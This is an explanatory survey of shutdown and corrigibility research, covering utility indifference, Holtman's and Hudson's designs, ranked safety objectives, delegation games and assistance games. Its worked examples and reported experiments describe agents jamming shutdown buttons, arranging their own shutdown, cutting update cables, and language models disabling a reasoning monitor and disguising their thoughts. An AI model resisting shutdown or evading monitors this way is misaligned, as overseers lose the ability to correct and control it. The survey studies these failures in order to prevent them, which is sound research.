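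Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down. Its principal has a 50% chance of pressing the shutdown button, and the agent can jam the button, which lowers its utility by 1. Leaving the button alone is worth 6 on average and jamming it is worth 9, so the agent jams it. Now add a correction of 8 to the agent's utility whenever the principal presses the button. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 whether or not she presses it, and jamming it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

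The correction has to be the right size. With only 4, leaving the button alone would be worth 8 and the agent would still jam it. With 12, a press would be worth 14, so the agent would gain by pressing the button itself or by frightening her into pressing it. The right size also changes as the agent works. If the agent finds a way to make carrying on worth 50, it needs a correction of 48. Soares and colleagues therefore have the agent calculate the correction from its own expectations. If U_N is its normal objective, U_S is its objective for shutting down and a is the action it takes before the possible press, the correction is

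f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

### Five conditions and what fails

Soares and colleagues set five conditions for a satisfactory objective:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents, or successors to itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises its normal objective.

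The corrected agent meets the first condition. The correction depends only on what the agent did before the press, so after the press the correction is constant and can't affect whether the agent shuts down. The agent also stops jamming the button, because it won't accept any loss in its normal objective just to change the probability of a press.

The fourth condition fails completely. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and including a stop command lowers its utility by 0.1. With the command, carrying on is worth 9.9 and shutting down is worth 2, so the correction is 7.9 and the agent gets 9.9 whether or not someone presses the button. Without the command, carrying on is worth 10. If someone presses the button, the machinery keeps running, which U_S scores at −100, but the correction rises to 110 and the agent still gets 10. The agent therefore leaves the command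 out, however much harm the machinery might cause, because the correction offsets the harm. For the same reason, it won't give up any utility to keep its own button working. Arbital's *Utility indifference* defines the problem as including the agent's desire to preserve the switch, so by that standard the correction doesn't solve it.

Conditions 2 and 3 fail because the correction uses the value of carrying on *given that nobody presses the button*. The agent can raise that value by arranging a press whenever things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so carrying on is worth 10 and the correction makes a press worth 10 too. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 either way. An agent that can't reach its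 button might commit to doing something destructive after any disappointment, so that people press it. It also has a reason to stop people from pressing the button after good news.

Armstrong had recommended tying the adjustment to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent can't influence. That would rule out the arm, but the agent can influence whether a person presses a button. The fifth condition holds only in an odd sense, because until the button is pressed, the agent acts as if it were certain that it never will be. Designers would also have to write U_S, and it isn't obvious what counts as a safe shutdown for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

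### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) repairs several of these failures and tests the result on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car adds 2 to the agent's utility until people press a button to end petrol production, and subtracts 2 afterwards. Each electric car always adds 1. The agent makes ten cars per step, or nine if it also lobbies people to press the button later or sooner. Without a correction, it lobbied for delay whenever it had any lobbying power.

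When the button is pressed, Holtman's correction gives the agent the utility it would have received from then on under the old rules, minus what a properly corrected agent would receive under the new ones. If the factory ran forever with Holtman's discount factor of 0.9, ten petrol cars per step would be worth 200 and ten electric cars 100, so the correction would be 100. The agent would get 200 whether or not the button was pressed, and in the simulations it stopped lobbying.

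The forward-looking correction also makes the arm less attractive. Holtman offered agents a gamble that would either double one step's production or wipe it out, and if they lost, an arm pressed the button. An agent with a correction like the one Soares and colleagues proposed gambled even when its chance of winning was 30%. Holtman's agent gambled only when its chance was at least 50%, the point at which the odds alone justified the bet.

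Holtman attributes part of the earlier failure to Soares and colleagues' choice to model the agent's objective as outside the world, where nothing can alter it and the agent has no reason to protect it. In Holtman's model, the agent might build a successor with different rules for what to do after a press. Suppose this successor would earn only 60 under the proper rules. The correction still subtracts the 100 that a successor that kept the proper rules would earn, so the agent gets 60 + 200 − 100 = 160 instead of 200. The agent has a reason to preserve the rules as long as a press is possible.

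The agent still has no reason to preserve the equipment it will need after the button press. In one simulation, it could have saved its electric assembly line from a later breakdown by giving up one petrol car, but it didn't. Holtman makes maintaining such equipment a sixth condition, and meets it by adding a penalty of 10,000 whenever a corrected agent would lack the means to do its job. With the penalty, the agent saved the line.

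Other problems remain:

- Disabling the button must cost the agent something. When pressing or disabling it raised that step's production by 1%, the agent did one or the other.
- The agent may build a plant for petrol engines with no stop command, because its rules count only finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer machines they can redirect, but doesn't prove it.
- Outsiders can bribe the agent to drop the correction. Six free petrol cars were enough in the simulation. A penalty for changing its objective raised the price to about 5,000 cars, but would also make the agent easier to blackmail.

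Holtman found another problem while working on the proof. The correction subtracts the utility an imagined agent would get, so the real agent can gain by building a device that would sabotage the imagined one. A revised correction removes this incentive. The proofs for both versions assume that the agent succeeds in protecting its objective, which no agent can do in every possible world.

Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance. Holtman's agent does lose performance, because it invests as if nobody will ever press the button. In one run, it spent the step before the press upgrading a petrol line that it never used.

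### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different approach, which is to give the agent an easy way to refuse updates and then reward it for not using it. The transformation has five steps:

1. Split every action a into two versions. Version a₀ rejects any update that arrives while the agent is acting, and a₁ accepts it. Rejecting is free.
2. Calculate Q(s, a₀), the total reward that the original objective predicts for the rejecting version in situation s, assuming the agent goes on pursuing that objective.
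3. Pay this amount as an immediate reward for *both* versions.
4. Add a small bonus δ for the accepting version.
5. Set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent ignores all later rewards.

The new reward is therefore Q(s, a₀) for rejecting and Q(s, a₀) + δ for accepting. The agent ignores later rewards, so it loses nothing if someone changes its objective in the next step. It can still plan ahead because Q already includes an action's long-term consequences.

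Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target. On the direct route, a shutdown signal arrives half the time. The robot can instead take a detour to a button that disables the signal, but the detour reduces its reward by 1.

| Action | Original objective | Transformed objective (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, reject | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 10.5 |
| Detour, reject | 9 | 9 |
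| Detour, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original objective, the robot takes the direct route and rejects the signal. If the designer only forbids rejection, it makes the detour, because 9 is more than 5. If she gives it 12 for shutting down, it tries to trigger the signal. Under the transformed objective, it takes the direct route and accepts the signal. The robot gets δ for choosing to accept, whether or not a signal comes, so it can't get more by triggering one. The detour also has no benefit in the calculation of Q, where the robot can avoid shutdown by freely rejecting the signal.

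Hudson proves that this transformation works for any objective that doesn't directly depend on which objective the agent has. Until someone first requests an update, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original objective, provided that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to the objective behind them. The agent also accepts interruptions partway through an action. It can't raise its reward by tampering with the reward system, because it receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

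The agent won't sacrifice expected utility to break the update channel, but it has little reason to protect it. If the quickest route to the target runs over the cable that carries the signal, Q reflects only the time saved, and the robot cuts the cable. Hudson acknowledges that such side effects are possible and that the method doesn't discourage sabotage that loses the agent nothing, so designers have to ensure that disrupting the channel reduces the agent's expected utility at least slightly. An extended version penalises the agent for creating other agents that would resist updates, but requires a list of the actions that create them. The agent could also do serious damage before anyone requests an update, and whoever controls the channel could give it a worse objective.

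### What Hudson's experiments found

In a grid world, agents had to pass one authorised and one unauthorised shutdown signal, each of which came 90% of the time. They were meant to disable only the unauthorised signal. When both signals were active, agents with the transformed objective accepted the authorised shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, compared with at most 9% for any other method. Agents that were unable to reject the authorised shutdown disabled its signal in 63% of runs.

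A second experiment tested changes of objective. Agents collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit triggered an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. Agents that couldn't refuse the update learned to avoid supervised fruit. A large reward for being updated worked about as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful. When fruit was scarce, 74% of the agents offered this reward accepted an update, compared with 95% of the agents with the transformed objective.

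The third experiment gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and the prompt told them to cheat. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it caught them. When the goal was to pass without getting caught, the models disabled the monitor 73% of the time and tried to disguise their reasoning 17% of the time. When the goal was transformed to "act as though you will disable the monitor" without actually disabling it, those rates fell to 1% and 0.1%. The models may simply have followed the instruction not to disable the monitor, so the experiment provides little evidence about models trained on a transformed reward. Hudson leaves testing such models to future work.

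Thornley has proposed another approach, in which the agent has no preference between histories of different lengths and so won't give anything up to prolong its own. *The Veto Variable* notes that this would work without any uncertainty about the objective. Hudson objects that the approach can reduce performance, and that such an agent would treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

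### Ranking safety above the task

A designer could instead make obedience more important than anything the agent might gain by disobeying. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show why a finite bonus isn't enough. Suppose an agent gets 20 units of utility for obeying a shutdown order, and each unfinished task is worth 8. It obeys with two tasks left, because it gives up only 16, but disobeys with three left, because it would give up 24. An infinite bonus would make every obedient plan infinitely good, so the agent couldn't choose between them.

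Their solution is a *lexicographic* ordering, in which the agent first compares plans by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and considers its tasks only to break ties. Such an ordering is harder to apply to vaguer rules. If "do not kill" outranks every task, an agent can't drive to fetch coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, just as they have a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

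Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five objectives: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Technically, the agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅. The sum behaves like a ranking because the task reward stays between −B and B and the weights satisfy

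α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅ and α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

where c is the size of the smallest side effect that the design has to prevent. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, weights of 35, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. If the agent acts without approval, its score for waiting falls from 1 to −1, which loses 70. The most it could gain on truthfulness, side effects and the task together is 44 + 21 + 2 = 67.

Nayebi's main theorem covers a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. Under these conditions, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch usable, sends only true messages, avoids irreversible effects and then does the task as well as it can. The theorem holds even if the human makes mistakes, because the reward for waiting doesn't depend on her judgement, but it assumes that the five scores measure what they should. An agent with such a policy would ask for approval before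 every action, like the household robot that checks before picking up each mug.

A further theorem covers many rounds and agents that create copies of themselves. It bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly, but one of its assumptions is very restrictive. Each safety margin has to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for side effects is at most α₄, which is less than a quarter of M, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9, meaning that the agent gives the next step's reward less than a ninth of the weight of the current one. Larger weights α don't help, because M grows with them. Hudson's agent ignores later rewards altogether, but its immediate reward includes a forecast of them, which the reward of Nayebi's agent lacks.

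Copies inherit the five objectives, but an attacker could overwrite them. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Replacement, added terms or both

Utility indifference adds a term to the agent's objective so that the agent accepts a later replacement. The agent keeps its normal objective, U_N, until a button press replaces it with U_S, and the added term ensures that the agent loses nothing from the change. Holtman's design does the same and adds penalties to protect the equipment and the objective itself.

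Nayebi's design adds four terms to the task reward instead of replacing it, and limits the task reward with a bound B. Without that bound, a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh the safety terms, which is the usual weakness of added terms, just as the package with a commission of 100 outweighed the traveller's interests. The strict order of Benavoli and colleagues needs no bound because it doesn't add the two parts together.

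Hudson's transformation replaces both the reward function and the discount factor, and then adds δ. But it calculates the new reward from the old objective, so if u_A was wrong, the agent will keep making the same mistakes until somebody notices and sends an update.

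## Is a principal always best served by an agent with exactly her utility?

Even if a designer knows the principal's utility, u_P, and can make it the agent's whole objective, a different objective can serve the principal better. This can happen if a competitor reacts to how her agent behaves, if the agent can't plan or learn well enough to pursue u_P effectively, or if many agents act at once.

### A manager who oversells

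The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people can gain by committing to act against their own interests. In the 1980s, John Vickers and other economists applied this idea to firms. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies owners who care only about profit but can tell their managers to pursue something else.

In a variant of the earlier Cournot example, the two firms' owners first choose their managers' instructions. The managers, who know both sets of instructions, then choose outputs q₁ and q₂. Each unit sells for 12 − q₁ − q₂ more than it costs, so if firm 1's manager maximises profit and expects the rival to make q₂, he produces (12 − q₂)/2. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16, for the same total of 32 as before.

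Suppose the first owner tells her manager to maximise profit plus a bonus of s₁ per unit sold. The manager acts as if the margin were s₁ higher. If the other owner offers a bonus of s₂, the outputs settle at

q₁ = (12 + 2s₁ − s₂)/3 and q₂ = (12 + 2s₂ − s₁)/3.

With a bonus of 3 at the first firm and none at the second, the firms produce 6 and 3. The margin falls to 3, so the first firm earns 18 and its rival 9. The bonus need not cost the owner anything, because she can reduce the manager's fixed pay to match. Unlike bonuses that persuade an agent with its own aims to work, this one goes to a manager who would have maximised profit without it.

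The second owner can do the same. The first firm's profit is (12 + 2s₁ − s₂)(12 − s₁ − s₂)/9, which is highest when s₁ = (12 − s₂)/4. Each owner's bonus is the best choice given the other's only when s₁ = s₂ = 2.4. Each firm then makes 4.8 units at a margin of 2.4 and earns 11.52.

| Bonus at first firm | Bonus at second firm | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
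| 3 | 0 | 18 | 9 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |
| 0 | 2.4 | 10.24 | 17.92 |

Both owners would be better off if neither offered a bonus, but an owner who dropped hers alone would fall from 11.52 to 10.24.

### What the rival has to know

The bonus works only if the rival manager reacts to it. If the first owner keeps her bonus of 3 secret, the rival manager still makes 4 units. Her manager makes 5.5, the margin falls to 2.5, and she earns 13.75, less than she would have earned without the bonus.

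The rival must also believe that the instruction will stand. Once the rival has cut its output to 3, the first owner would like to cancel the bonus secretly. Her manager would then make 4.5 units and earn her 20.25. A rival who suspected this would have no reason to cut back so far.

If the agents play repeatedly, the principals don't have to announce what utilities they have given them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who enter their costs into a learning program that then competes for them. Understating the cost of each unit by 3 has the same effect as a bonus of 3, and the paper's example gives profits in the same ratios as 16, 18 and 11.52. The rival's program has no access to what the user entered and adapts only to the larger output. In another of the paper's games, however, both users end up better off by misreporting than if they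 had been honest.

The best distortion depends on how the firms compete. Suppose the firms sell slightly different products and choose prices instead of quantities. Each sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and production is free. Managers who maximise profit charge 4, and each firm earns 32. Here an owner gains by *penalising* sales, because her manager then charges more and the rival raises its price too. At equilibrium the penalty is about 0.55 per unit and each firm earns about 33.3. A sales bonus would reduce the owner's profit in this market. The effect of delegation also depends on timing. In *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011), where firms choose their quantities one after another, delegation benefits the firms that move late and hurts those that move early.

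Fershtman and Judd point out a weakness in their own result. If the second owner orders her manager to make exactly 4 units whatever happens, no bonus at the first firm can change that, and the first owner does best to have her manager make 4 as well. Both owners then earn 16. They argue, however, that owners usually don't know demand in advance, so owners want managers who can respond to it, and such managers will also respond to a rival's bonus.

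The distortion disappears when the agent has no rivals to influence. With n firms in the quantity game, the equilibrium bonus is 12(n − 1)/(n² + 1). This is zero for a monopolist and about 0.12 with a hundred firms, when there is hardly any profit left to compete for.

### Rewards for agents with limited abilities

An agent with no rivals can still do badly at pursuing its principal's utility. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes between the reward an agent learns from and its fitness, the measure by which somebody judges its life. An agent's *optimal reward function* is the one that leads it to the highest average fitness.

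In one of their experiments, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry. Water earns it nothing directly, but it can't eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, giving each agent 75,000 steps to learn by trial and error. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, a difference of 0.04 between being thirsty and not, when eating was worth 0.5 or more. If avoiding thirst was worth too much, the agent drank often and ate too little.

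The thirst penalty helps the agent learn sooner, as a shaping bonus does. With unlimited time, this learning method would find the best policy even if the agent were rewarded only for eating.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ask whether an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's. In their experiment, the designer wants an artificial bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird lives in three dead-end corridors, and when it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches one. It plans well but doesn't remember where it has just looked. Sorg and colleagues compared the designer's own reward, which the bird gets only for eating, with one that it also gets for doing things it hasn't done recently in the same place.

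| Agent | Worms per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | 0.9 |
| Random movement | 600 |
| Best reward found | 7,450 |
| Agent that remembers where it has looked | 11,530 |

The bird with the designer's reward did far worse than one moving at random. It probably went back to wait where it had last eaten, the one place where the next worm never appears. The best reward gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating, so the bird kept moving on, which made up for much of its missing memory.

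In a related experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. At intermediate planning depths, giving the bird a reward different from the designer's own helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning did. When the bird could plan eight steps ahead, it could always plan its way to the worm, and no reward did better than the designer's own.

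These gains depend on the designer being able to measure what she really wants. Sorg and colleagues found their rewards by simulating many agents and counting worms. A designer who can't state or observe her utility can't run this search. The method in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) adjusts the reward while the agent is running, but it still needs the designer's measure to determine which adjustments help.

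A reward that suits one agent may not suit its successor. If an upgrade gave the bird a memory but left its reward unchanged, the bird would be a competent agent that cared mostly about novelty. Some rewards carry over between settings. Sorg and colleagues built one world with a dark room in which the agent couldn't tell where it was, and another with a fan that blew it off course. In both, they rewarded the agent for staying away from places where its predictions kept failing. The reward tuned for the dark room earned 0.078 worms per step in the windy world, close to the 0.081 from the reward tuned for that world and more than twice the 0.034 from the designer's own reward. But the agent had the same abilities in both worlds, so the comparison doesn't show how the reward would work for a better agent.

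### Faithful agents that get in each other's way

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study groups in which each principal has her own agent. In a version of their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to the passenger, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion reduces each passenger's utility by 3 if both cars take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road.

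Each car has exactly its passenger's utility. The motorway is better whatever the other car does, since it gives 3 instead of 2 if the other car takes the motorway and 6 instead of 0 if the other car takes the beach road. Both cars therefore take the motorway, and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the beach road, each passenger would average 4.

Adding the total payoff to each car's objective could fix this. If each car's objective is its own passenger's payoff plus at least half the total, having one car on each road becomes an equilibrium. But if only one car changes, its passenger gets 2 and the other gets 6. A passenger is therefore better served by a less faithful car only if the other passenger's car changes too.

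Sourbut and colleagues use four measures to separate the ways in which such a group can fail:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, after rescaling both so that units don't matter. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- Individual capability is how well an agent responds to what the others do. An agent that could get anything from 2 to 3 and gets 2.8 scores 0.8.
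- Collective alignment compares each agent's preferences with the welfare of the whole group. It is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences.
- Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best joint outcome the agents close. If the two cars manage to average 3.5, they score 0.5.

When both cars take the motorway, they score 1 on both individual measures and 0 on collective capability. On the scale that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, the cars' collective alignment is about 0.35.

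Perfect scores on the individual measures don't guarantee high welfare. Sourbut and colleagues prove that two faithful, fully capable agents with two actions each can have a single equilibrium that loses almost the whole range of possible welfare. Large losses are possible even when the agents' preferences are nearly identical. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Both players mostly prefer high numbers, but each gains by naming a number just below the other's, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

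Even agents that cooperate perfectly may not maximise their principals' total utility. Suppose one option is worth 5 to each of two principals, and another is worth 0 to the first and 6 to the second. If the second agent's utility is its principal's multiplied by ten, the agents compare 5 + 50 with 0 + 60 and choose the second option. The principals' total is then 6 instead of 10, although neither option is better for both of them. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the agents' utilities are scaled in the same proportions as the principals'.

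They also generated random games with about ten outcomes each, varying one measure at a time and holding the other three at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment affected welfare more than capability did, though they attribute this partly to how easy it is to coordinate in small games.

### Cars that minimise everyone's delay

Many agents can also fail a principal even when they all share her utility. Suppose a city wants to minimise the total delay of all its cars and gives each car that objective. The *price of anarchy* measures how badly such a system can turn out. It is the total delay at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total.

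Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, consider games in which delay on each road rises in proportion to traffic. Each car puts weight 1 − α on its own delay and α on the total. Building on earlier work, they show that the price of anarchy can be as high as

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α),

but no higher. This is 5/2 when every car is selfish and 3 when every car minimises the total. In the worst case, then, the city does worse with cars that have exactly its utility.

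A small example with three cars reaches this limit. Each car has its own main road, where the delay is twice the number of cars on the road, and its own side road, where the delay equals the number of cars on the road. A car's short route uses its own two roads. Its long route uses both of the other cars' main roads and one of their side roads, with each car using a different side road. If all three take their short routes, each has a delay of 2 + 1 = 3, for a total of 9. If all take their long routes, each main road carries two cars and each side road carries one, so each car's delay is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, for a total of 27.

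A selfish car would leave the long route, because switching cuts its delay from 9 to 8. The other cars would follow, and all three would end up on their short routes. But the first car to switch also adds 1 to the others' combined delay, so the total stays at 27. A car that minimises the total has no reason to move, so all three can stay where they are. Chen and colleagues explain that altruistic players accept more situations as stable because they count the harm a change does to others.

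This result is about the worst equilibrium. The best one cannot get worse when cars care more about total delay, because a fleet that has reached the lowest possible delay has no reason to leave it. Altruism also improves the worst case in some games. If each car is a negligible part of the traffic and delays are linear, the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 with selfish cars to 1 with fully altruistic ones. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) finds a similar improvement when each player chooses one machine from a shared set. If a fraction α of the players are fully altruistic and the rest selfish, the bound is (4 − 2α)/(3 − α), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1.

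### When exactly her utility is best

If one program chose all three routes, it would send each car along its short route. More generally, suppose a single agent chooses from a set of policies, each with a fixed expected utility for the principal. An agent that maximises u_P picks the best policy for her, so an agent with any other objective, choosing from the same set, can't do better for her.

The argument assumes that the agent can find the best policy, which the forgetful bird couldn't. It also assumes that a policy's value doesn't depend on what others know about the agent's objective, which is false in the duopoly. When both assumptions hold and u_P is correct, the principal can't do better than to use an agent whose utility is u_P.

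Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves a related result for people who describe what they want to an automated proxy. If the other players' behaviour is held fixed, the most someone can gain by misdescribing what she wants is her payoff from the best action that any description could produce, minus her payoff from an honest description. In the duopoly, if the rival makes 4 units whatever happens, an honest description already leads to the best output, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

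Suppose a principal uses a proxy that bids whatever value she reports, in an auction where the winner pays their own bid. The item is worth 100 to her, and the highest competing bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If she reports 100, she pays 100 whenever she wins and gains nothing. If she reports 50, she wins half the time and gains 25 on average. Misreporting helps her because the proxy bids her reported value instead of choosing the bid that is best for her.

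Even in the duopoly, the owner could earn 18 without changing her manager's objective. A profit-maximising manager who could publicly commit to making 6 units before the rival chose would do so, and the rival would respond by making 3. The two cars could likewise keep their passengers' utilities and average 4 if they could make a binding agreement to take turns. In both cases the agents need a way to make credible commitments, and distorting their objectives is only one such way.

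## Can assistance games be solved and learned in practice?

An agent whose objective is exactly its principal's utility still has to find a good policy, and in an assistance game it must do so without knowing that utility. The paperclip and block-building games are small enough to solve by hand, but realistic tasks have far more states, actions and possible preferences.

Assistance games are hard to solve partly because the robot has to plan for changes in its belief as well as in the world. If the robot has 10 actions at each step and the human has 10 responses, looking five steps ahead means considering 100⁵, or ten billion, sequences.

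The number of policies also grows exponentially, even in a game where each player acts only once. With N possible preferences and M_H actions, the human has M_H^N policies, as in the coordinator's problem. An assistant with M_A actions has M_A^(M_H) policies, because it chooses a response to each of the human's actions. With 20 preferences and 10 actions each, there are 10²⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10³⁰ pairs of policies, too many to check one by one.

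### Learning over many rounds

In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published a theory of players who repeat an assistance game for T rounds and learn as they go. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, then the assistant sees her action and responds. Both get the same reward, between 0 and 1. The human's preference may change from round to round. The assistant never sees her preference, but it does see the reward, unlike the robot in the original game.

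*Assistance regret* measures the players' success as the gap between a target and their total reward. The target is a share α of the total that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. For example, if the best pair would have earned 800 over 1,000 rounds and α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, the target is about 506, so players who earned 450 have a regret of about 56. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

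Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give separate learning algorithms for the human and the assistant. With these algorithms, regret over T rounds, measured against the 63% target, grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, regret grows roughly as T^(1/2), and halving the average shortfall takes 4 times as many rounds.

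The proof first narrows the search through the huge number of policies. An assistant's policy works like a menu that lists one response for each human action. Given a menu, the human picks the entry that best suits her current preference, so the algorithm only has to search over menus. A new entry adds less to a menu that already has good ones, and there are fast approximate methods for problems with such diminishing returns. The method used here first allows fractional choices, such as a tenth of one response and nine tenths of another, and then randomly rounds them to whole ones.

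The rounding lowers the guarantee to 63%. Suppose ten different entries would each satisfy the human completely, and the fractional menu contains a tenth of each, which counts as satisfying her fully. If the rounding includes each entry independently with probability 0.1, the real menu contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With more entries and smaller fractions, this probability falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

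The players must also reach matching policies without a common planner. The human runs the menu algorithm on her own past preferences and plays her half of the policy pair it picks. For each of her actions, the assistant separately learns which responses earn the most, and it keeps trying alternatives in case she has changed her plan. The total regret is at most the menu algorithm's regret plus what the assistant loses while catching up after each change. To limit that loss, the human uses an algorithm that rarely changes plan, and the assistant uses one that adapts quickly. If they share a code, she can send the assistant the new policy whenever she switches, so it doesn't have to rediscover it.

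No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. To see why, suppose the human has three buttons and the assistant can prepare any of 50 hampers. She is satisfied if the hamper contains the item she wants that day. The players must choose three hampers, one for each button, that together cover as many items as possible. A computer can try all 19,600 combinations, but the number grows very quickly as buttons are added, and guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is then a known hard problem.

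This limit applies to the hardest games, so a typical assistant may achieve more than 63% of what is possible. The guarantee can also take a long time to become useful. If each player has 10 actions, the first regret bound after T rounds is 100 × T^(3/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. The players can lose at most T, so the bound is uninformative until they have played 100 million rounds, or 10,000 if they use the code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may depend too heavily on the number of actions.

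The theory also requires a lot of the human, who has to run the learning algorithm herself. Her preferences may change, but not in response to what the players do. With three possible preferences and two signals, an adversary who chose her preferences after seeing the earlier rounds could keep the players a sixth of a point per round below the best fixed pair, however long they played. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant whose help changes what its user wants.

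### Helping without seeing the reward

People rarely report a reward after every action. Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, study a helper that sees only the other agent's actions. It never observes the cost it is helping to minimise, or how that cost changes, and it doesn't try to infer the cost function. They prove that their algorithm still converges to optimal policies through repeated interaction. They also test it with people, and with a reinforcement learning agent that has to balance a pole on a moving cart.

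A helper can learn enough from a person's actions alone because the person responds to what it does. Suppose a woman and a motor push a heavy trolley that needs a combined push of 10. She wants to minimize the square of her own push plus the square of any shortfall. If the motor pushes with 4, she does best to push with 3. If the motor then adds a tenth of a unit for every unit she pushes beyond 3, she raises her push to about 3.14, which she would do only if more help reduced that sum. The motor can therefore increase its push without knowing the formula.

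Isa and colleagues' proof assumes that the cost slopes steeply wherever it is well above its minimum, and that the slope doesn't change abruptly. These conditions rule out plateaus and false minima. They suit tasks like pushing and steering, where people make continuous adjustments, better than discrete choices, such as between soup and salad.

### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), trains a neural network to play a much larger assistance game, without guarantees. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, and only the human sees the blueprint. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, with each position holding one of ten block types, including air. The assistant has over 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are valid at any moment. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments with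 assistance games had fewer than 20.

Both players earn 1 point for each action that brings the building a step closer to the blueprint and lose 1 for each that takes it a step further away. If the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that a stone block belongs in an empty position, placing one there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the chance were 40%, placing the block would be worth −0.2, so the assistant would do better to watch the human a little longer. The assistant needs little knowledge of the goal for some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations.

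Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant easily learned to build known houses but was almost no help when the goal was hidden. The shared reward depends partly on the human's actions, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point, so the feedback is very noisy. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing blocks usually loses points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

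AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a tree search to explore what would follow. In an assistance game, the search can't calculate what would follow because the goal and the human's future actions are unknown. AssistanceZero's network therefore has two extra outputs, one predicting the block type at each position of the finished house and the other predicting the human's next action.

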